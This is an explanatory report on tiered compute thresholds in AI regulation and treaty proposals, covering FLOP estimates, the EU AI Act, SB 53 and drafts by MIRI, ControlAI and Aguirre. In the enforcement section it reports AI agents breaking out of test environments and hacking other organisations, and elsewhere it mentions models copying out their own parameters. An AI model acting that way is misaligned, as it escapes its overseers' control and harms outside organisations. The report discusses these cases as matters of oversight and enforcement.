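# Tiered compute thresholds for notifying, licensing and banning AI training

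## What does a compute threshold measure, and what duties can it trigger?

A compute threshold is a number in a law or treaty proposal that sorts AI models by how much computation was used to train them. Models above the number bring extra duties for their developers, ranging from sending a regulator a form to not training the model at all. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, the first such threshold came in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced reporting duties for models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order on returning to office. By then the European Union had adopted its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its provider.

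Some plans set several thresholds, each triggering a stricter duty than the one below it. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, a mid-sized training run would need approval in advance, and a large one would be illegal. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind the thresholds.

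### Counting the arithmetic

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training.

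FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures speed. The Institute for Law & AI article compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, so a week of work at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The notation is easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPs" for the total number of operations and "FLOPS" for the number per second.

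Proposed compute thresholds can limit total computation, measured in FLOP, or computing speed, measured in FLOP/s. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists the two kinds of limit separately. A limit on total computation applies to a training run, while a limit on speed applies to a machine, regardless of how it is used. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites 10^20 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP as examples of such limits. A machine running at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

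Totals this large only fit on the page as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and each step up in the exponent multiplies the number by ten. So 10^27 looks only a little bigger than 10^24 but is a thousand times as much. If a machine needs one day to reach 10^24, it needs two years and nine months to reach 10^27. (Some documents write 1e26 for 10^26, and 2e26 for twice that.)

### From a model's size to its FLOP

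For a language model there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides these operations into two steps. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four.

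The European Commission (2025) works an example in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. A model with 3.8 billion parameters reads 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the same rule gives 3.8 × 10^25, about five hundred times as much. Erben and colleagues compared this with a fuller calculation that includes the extra work of processing long texts. The fuller calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple rule's estimate was about 6% too low.

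The formula holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in every step. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those go into the formula.

### From FLOP to chips and days

The other route starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50% on its methods page, *Estimation*. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%.

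Take the largest AI data centre in the world, which according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, which draws on satellite images and company disclosures, estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 1,112,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. Assume 40% utilisation, and assume that the whole site works on one training run (in practice several companies share it):

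1,112,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Over a day, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount of compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train that model, and at the same utilisation they would need about 68 days.

The table repeats the calculation for two smaller sites. One is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye estimate at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The other is a cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which hardware monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft agreement.

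| Total compute | Colossus 2 | Horinger | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 23 seconds | 5 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 minutes | 52 minutes | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | 38 minutes | 9 hours | 5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6 hours | 3.6 days | 50 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 days | 36 days | 500 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 26 days | 1 year | 5,000 years |

MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP is right only if the chips run at full theoretical speed the whole time. At a realistic utilisation they would take longer, which makes a small cluster even less practical for breaking the rule. But chips typically do twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its format, so a developer who trains in 8 bits could roughly halve the times in the table.

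### What goes into the total

Developers first train a model at length on a huge body of data (pre-training), then in shorter rounds that shape its behaviour and sharpen particular skills (post-training). Whether a threshold should count both is disputed. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only around 1% more compute, and that remeasuring each time would be very burdensome because downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

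The EU's Act uses a wider definition, counting "cumulative" compute that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a developer has a model write 100 training samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission expects the total to include the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The total excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. The wider definition has held up better. About 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went to post-training, and Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommend counting all computation that directly updates the parameters.

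The Commission accepts any estimation method accurate to within 30%. That error is small on a scale measured in powers of ten, but it matters to a developer whose estimate is 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, because the true figure could be above it.

### Four duties

The duties above a threshold depend on the rule that uses it, and they fall into four kinds. The last column of the table matters most to a developer.

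| Duty | What the developer must do | When | Can the authority say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the authority about a particular run or model | Around the time it crosses the line | No |
| Registration | Put a model, a company or a computing cluster on an official register | By a date that the rule sets | No |
| Licence | Apply for permission and wait for the answer | Before training starts | Yes, and it can withdraw permission later |
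| Prohibition | Refrain from training | Always | The rule has already said no |

The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know this one to three weeks before pre-training begins, so a regulator could hear of a run before it starts. Such early notice would tell the regulator little about the model, which can't be tested until it has been trained.

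Registration requirements can apply to hardware as well as to models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends registering computing clusters above a certain speed or memory size, alongside the rules on models, because a developer might otherwise arrange its hardware to avoid notice.

A licence shifts the burden to the developer, who cannot start training until the authority approves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a regime in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, those among the most capable of their time. The prior approval in MIRI's draft amounts to a licence for a single run, which the governing body could also monitor and pause.

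*How to Catch a GPU* divides thresholds more coarsely into "strict" ones, above which an activity is illegal, and "regulated" ones, above which it requires licensing or monitoring. This is convenient for a table of treaties, but it groups regulators that can only monitor an activity with those that can refuse to license it.

### Why count compute at all?

A government would rather base its rules on dangerous abilities than on compute, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have released it. They can calculate the total compute before training starts, once they have chosen the number of parameters and tokens, and they have good reason to get it right because large runs cost millions of dollars.

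Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used, at least in principle. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model's design or its data. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for two estimates, one from the parameters and one from the hardware, and investigate when the two differ. Little such checking happens yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

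Heim and Koessler estimate that compute for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding salaries and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore does not affect universities and small companies. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark score. A developer might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing much else, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

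The link between compute and danger is contested. More compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting text) quite smoothly, in patterns researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more ability, but less smoothly. According to the Institute for Law & AI article, early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. More ability tends to bring more risk, but that depends heavily on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler favour thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and better training methods weaken the link further over time.

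One alternative to a compute threshold is a limit based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits of this kind. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in this approach too. Loss also does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that any useful threshold has to be a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure.

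### Filter or cap

How much the crudeness of a compute threshold matters depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler want to use it as an initial filter. Regulators would look more closely at models above the threshold, and evaluations would then determine which safeguards each model needs. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses user numbers in the same way by requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. The Institute for Law & AI article takes the same view. *Beyond Training* (2026) also calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen", but objects that no existing threshold attaches any duty to the computation a finished model uses when it answers questions.

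Some mistakes are acceptable when a compute threshold is used as a filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does an unnecessary evaluation. If it misses a dangerous one, regulators may still be able to act; the EU, for example, can classify a model as a systemic risk even when it falls below the threshold. A licensing threshold is also a filter, because it triggers a review that other evidence can decide, but the regulator can then refuse the licence.

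A compute cap makes all training above the line illegal, with no second stage in which a model could be shown to be safe. MIRI argues that a sufficiently dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists, so an evaluation after training would come too late. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right move is to brake. Its draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, and this restriction should make compute a steadier guide to ability than it is today.

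The two camps also disagree about whether stricter duties should have higher or lower thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that, other things equal, a stricter duty calls for a higher threshold, because a rough measure should not impose heavy burdens on many developers. MIRI's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU asks for evaluations and incident reports. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value, but thinks one set too high would be worse. That judgement depends on whether a dangerous model could be brought under control after it was trained.

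## Which plans set several compute levels, and where are the levels?

The first plans with several compute levels appeared in 2023. Like them, most later plans have an authority monitor or approve training above one threshold and ban training above a higher one. The thresholds vary widely, with the lowest ban starting at 10^24 FLOP and the highest at 10^27, a thousand times as much. One plan bans dangerous abilities rather than training above a set amount of compute.

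The plans also differ in how they count compute for fine-tuned models. Some count only the fine-tuning, while others add the compute used to train the original model, which can put the new model over a threshold.

### Two drafts from 2023

A proposal that circulated on an online forum in 2023 set two compute thresholds, called Frontier and Horizon. Specialist inspectors from a state or an international body would oversee any training run above the Frontier threshold while it was under way. Runs above the Horizon threshold would be banned by default. The proposal gives no number for either threshold, but both would rise slightly every day, so that capabilities don't jump when a pause ends, and both could fall quickly if a board of experts voted that a discovery had made training more efficient.

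Under the proposal, a developer would have to count every computation in a model's history, including any from before September 2021. The total would cover the base model the developer started from, any model that generated part of the training data, and any models used to make those. The proposal would also weight operations by number format, counting an 8-bit multiplication as 1 standard FLOP, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 64-bit one as 1.33, but it leaves these weights open to negotiation.

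Under this rule, a model's compute total includes all of its earlier training. If someone uses 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, the law treats the result as a 10^25 FLOP model. This stops developers from getting under a threshold by splitting one big run into several smaller ones. It would also put a university lab over the threshold whenever it adapted a large open model, and the lab might have no way of finding out how much compute the original developer had used.

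In the same year, Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted a treaty whose main provision is a global compute cap, which bans AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold. This threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP. A lower Danger Threshold starts at 10^21 FLOP, and anyone who develops or uses a system above it must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use in training.

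Under this treaty, states would have to prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as their development. Read literally, that would have made it illegal to run some models already on the market. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the institute's own later draft. That put the leading model of the day at more than ten times the proposed cap.

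Each state would enforce the treaty at home and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. They would also negotiate a new international agency, which would take over adjusting both thresholds.

### Licences from a national regulator

Unlike a treaty, a licensing law needs only one government's agreement. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy organisation, drafted a model bill, the Responsible Advanced AI Act, which sorts AI systems into levels of concern. In October of that year the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, which lays out three phases of policy. The first phase introduces national rules and aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing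 those rules.

ControlAI then wrote short briefs for lawmakers, as part of a 2025 campaign called the Direct Institutional Plan. The American brief, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes three kinds of licence, two of which depend on a number:

- A developer needs a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP.
- A cloud provider or data centre needs a compute licence if it operates above 10^17 FLOP/s.
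- A developer who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application licence, whatever the amount of compute.

The training threshold matches the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but here it triggers a licence. The hardware threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is strict, since it corresponds to only about 100 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a data centre of that size would need about eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so most sites that need a compute licence could not complete a licensable training run on their own in a reasonable time. ControlAI wants to license them anyway, so that nobody can use large amounts of computing power for unregulated development.

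ControlAI sets no compute cap above these lines, but it bans particular abilities and behaviours, including general intelligence beyond the human level, escape from a system's designated environment, and AI systems that improve other AI systems. These bans apply to models of any size, even those too small to need a licence, so a dangerous model small enough to fall under a compute cap would still be illegal. The drawback is that a company could apply for a licence in good faith, train the model, and only then discover that it had built something illegal.

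The American regulator would grow out of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up inside the Department of Commerce in 2023. ControlAI would make it an independent agency with a bipartisan panel of commissioners, like the Securities and Exchange Commission, but acknowledges in a footnote that Congress might prefer to leave it in the department. ControlAI also suggests funding the regulator through fees on the companies it regulates. In a second version of the brief, for other countries, ControlAI keeps both numbers and proposes turning each country's AI safety institute into an independent regulator. In both versions, an expert board would define the key thresholds, so 10^25 and 10^17 are starting values.

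### Aguirre's cap at 10^27

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes the ban with the highest compute threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay dated 5 March, argues that governments should "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers would instead build "Tool AI", Aguirre's term for powerful systems that lack at least one of those properties or have them only to a degree that people can control.

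*Keep the Future Human* gives two compute levels in its appendixes. Companies would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a government database, and nobody could train a model above 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre presents these figures as one example of how the policy could work, so they are less firm than numbers in a draft treaty.

Aguirre's plan also sets two limits on computing speed. Any fast-linked cluster that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. No AI system could run at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s or a tenth of Colossus 2. No other plan here forbids running a legally trained model above a certain speed. Aguirre's does so because a system that thinks very fast may be hard to control even if it is no cleverer than existing ones. Both limits allow a lot of computing. Training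 a model on a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster at 40% utilisation would take about nine and a half months to reach the training cap.

Aguirre sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, and only the top tier depends on compute. A model enters RT-4 if it exceeds the cap of either 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use. The lower tiers depend on how many of three properties a system has in strong form: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as strong in intelligence but not in generality. GPT-4 counts as general but not as strongly autonomous or intelligent, which puts it in RT-1. A system strong in all three falls into RT-3 even if its developer used very little compute, and would need advance approval of a safety plan.

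So a developer would have to check two sets of rules. A narrow model above 10^25 FLOP would have to go into the database because of its training compute, while a much smaller model that is strong in two of the properties would need registration because of its capabilities. Aguirre also wants developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems to pay for any harm they cause, even if they were not at fault, but a third threshold would exempt models that use less compute. It would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so no more than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for use.

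Keep the Future Human counts compute much as the Frontier and Horizon proposal does. The total for a fine-tuned model includes the compute used to train the model it started from. The total for a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's output, includes the larger model's total. The EU doesn't count the larger model's compute, so a small distilled model could be well below the EU threshold but above the same number under Aguirre's rules. Aguirre doesn't count models that a developer trains and then discards based on human judgment.

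The United States would act first, with its executive branch telling companies to stop planning training runs above 10^27. An American agency would then set up the register within about a year. The United States would negotiate with China and other chip-making countries to create an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the limits would be legally binding in every country that signed. If other countries refused similar steps, the United States could lift its own pause.

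### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft puts its ban a thousand times lower. In November 2025 four members of its Technical Governance Team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full text with fifteen articles and a commentary. The halt they propose could last for decades, while people go on using today's AI. Three of its numbers apply to training:

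- Above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, a run needs approval and monitoring.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the Strict Post-training Threshold, any further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, all training is illegal.

The ban begins at the same figure as in the 2023 treaty, but the lower threshold is ten times higher than the treaty's. The two drafts treat existing models very differently. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have publicly released the parameters of many of them, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The newer draft lets people continue to use these models and restricts only how much further they can train them.

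The middle line exists because even a tiny amount of fine-tuning on one of those models would break the ban if all its earlier training counted toward the total, as in the 2023 forum proposal. MIRI's draft counts the later training separately and allows up to 10^23 FLOP of it. That is more than enough for ordinary fine-tuning but too little for the heavy post-training behind recent reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and if a fifth of that went to post-training, as Erben and colleagues estimated, the post-training alone used about eight times the limit.

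The draft also requires developers to count either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, as it does in the EU.

The draft requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their combined speed is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly a sixth of the speed at which ControlAI would require a licence. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, work on the same job or have a fast enough connection. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in a building would be exactly at the limit, and adding a third would mean all three had to be in a declared and monitored facility.

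Authority would rest mainly with the United States and China. Both would sit on an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the system day to day. An earlier version of the text gave these decisions to a more centralised international agency, the ISIA. Its *Article IV*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, already exempted runs below 10^22 FLOP from oversight, and it allowed the agency's council to approve exceptions to the limits by a two-thirds majority. The later draft relies more on American and Chinese intelligence services and less on a neutral agency, because neither country is likely to trust anyone else's account of its rival.

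Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study before any government adopts them. Six months later, MIRI repeated all three training levels and the cluster limit in its May 2026 summary. The summary also outlines a gradual route to the agreement. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking AI hardware at home. Next they would notify each other of major training runs in advance, and verifiable limits on training would follow.

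### Plan A

The most detailed recent plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appears to have no tiers of training compute. It is a year-by-year scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, published it on 9 July 2026 and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its lead author, Thomas Larsen, also founded the Center for AI Policy, so it is very unlikely that the plan lacks tiers because he was unfamiliar with the idea.

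Plan A mainly regulates chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections. Every data centre that trains AI would also publish basic information such as the size of its training runs. This reporting duty is like the lowest tier of other plans, but the article's list of rules gives no FLOP threshold for it.

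Where Plan A sets numerical thresholds, they are amounts of hardware. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), declarations would start with companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, at a cost of about $100 million. Within a year, the authorities would account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. This second threshold is 175 times the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

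Plan A's limits on training change over time. All new training stops in 2029, the first year of the deal, which makes Plan A stricter that year than any of the plans with thresholds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capabilities that the two countries raise together. The blog's article on chips also mentions a compute ceiling common to all companies, but gives no figure for it.

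A permanent cap on compute would conflict with the rest of Plan A, which steers progress towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. MIRI's draft tries to limit both bigger runs and better algorithms. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that Plan A's choice would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. Total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (a runaway process of AI improving AI) about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as at the start, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times as fast.

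Without fixed levels, governments have to settle each case as it comes up. At one point in the scenario, American regulators want to ban a new Chinese training method, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents argue until they reach a bargain. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the main purpose of an international agreement is to provide a procedure for such disputes, and doubts that either country would sign without one. One of the scenario's creators replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that research transparency with case-by-case bargaining would still be a big improvement on the present. A numerical threshold would give negotiators something definite to sign, but it wouldn't have settled this dispute, which was about a training method, not the size of a run.

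National laws could still set tiers. Hamamoto notes that the AI Futures Project followed up the scenario in August 2026 with tentative proposals for domestic regulation, which are separate from the international deal.

### The levels side by side

The training lines below are in FLOP. Speeds in brackets convert H100-equivalents at 990 trillion operations per second.

| Plan | Main authority | Lower training line | Training ban | Hardware and speed lines |
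|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier and Horizon proposal, 2023 | State or international inspectors, with an expert board | Frontier: no number | Horizon: no number | None |
| Miotti treaty draft, 2023 | States, then a new international agency | 10^21 | 10^24 | No number |
| ControlAI briefs, 2025 | National regulators | 10^25 | Depends on abilities and behaviour, not compute | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s |
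| Aguirre, March 2025 | US agency, then an international one | 10^25 | 10^27 | Remote permission from 10^18 FLOP/s; ban on running AI above 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Coalition led by the US and China | 10^22 | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
| Plan A, July 2026 | Consortium built on a US–China deal | No number | All new training in 2029, then a moving ceiling | First declarations above 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10^19 FLOP/s) |

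## What must developers report at the lowest tier?

The laws that set compute thresholds for AI developers require them to report information, but none requires them to get permission before training. Such laws are in force in the European Union and California, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. They differ in how large a model has to be, whether the developer reports before or after training, and whether the information goes to a regulator or to the public. Among the proposed plans, Aguirre's also requires reporting at its lowest tier, while MIRI's draft requires approval at its lowest tier, which starts at 10^22 FLOP.

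### The EU's lower line, 10^23

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin well below the 10^25 FLOP line. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. That is hard for a developer to check, so the European Commission added a compute threshold. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

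The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick in *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because several of the small models it had used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it formally meets the test. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

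Crossing 10^23 does not oblige anyone to notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that puts such a model on the EU market must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on request
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
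- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the documentation or appoint the representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so almost nobody who adapts that model would qualify. A company that does exceed the threshold only has to document its own changes.

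### The EU's upper line, 10^25

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. The two-week notification duty applies to these models. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep counting for as long as they develop the model, in case later training pushes the total over it.

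The notification can be short, but it must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer arrived at it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems. Open-source developers get no exemptions at this level.

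A developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises including the model's architecture, number of parameters, how the developer selected the data, and which tools the model will use. Safeguards don't count as an argument, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a risk that someone has to manage.

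The duties still apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end when it tells the developer, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If it plans to reject the arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision and hear the reply.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. A developer that crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission can face a fine.

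The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those listed for sensitive uses, banned some further uses of AI, and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper confirms that the rules for general-purpose models stayed in place, and the Commission's annotated text of Article 52 shows no changes to the notification procedure.

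### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

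Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand a model's parameters and source code for testing, with at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence that the developer broke the law and a risk of serious damage. This gives the EU some of the power of a licensing authority, but the Commission needs evidence of a violation first, and its order would stop the sale of the model rather than its training.

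So far the Commission appears to have used only the mildest of these powers. By early September it had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

The first hard case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations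 could open that month or in January.

The case may depend on an exemption in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. Stanciuc cites unnamed people who say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support this wider reading, since they count a model's "lifecycle" from the main pre-training run and require risk assessment throughout it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could know that a developer was training a very large model but have little power over how the developer handled it until it went on the market.

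### The American laws

The 2023 executive order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast internal connections, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. The government intended these thresholds to be provisional, but President Trump rescinded the order before anyone had revised them.

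One federal rule with compute thresholds for notification and prohibition is still in force, but it applies to investors rather than developers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes this Treasury rule, which has covered American investment in Chinese technology companies since January 2025. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The rule prohibits such deals above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24 FLOP for systems trained mainly on biological sequences.

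The main American law for developers is now California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 FLOP. All developers of these models have safety and transparency duties. Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have additional duties, including publishing summaries of their risk assessments and a company-wide plan for managing catastrophic risks.

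The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up could raise a billion dollars, spend it on one training run, and have lighter duties than an established company with a weaker model. California's legislature acknowledges in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks and that the state may need further legislation.

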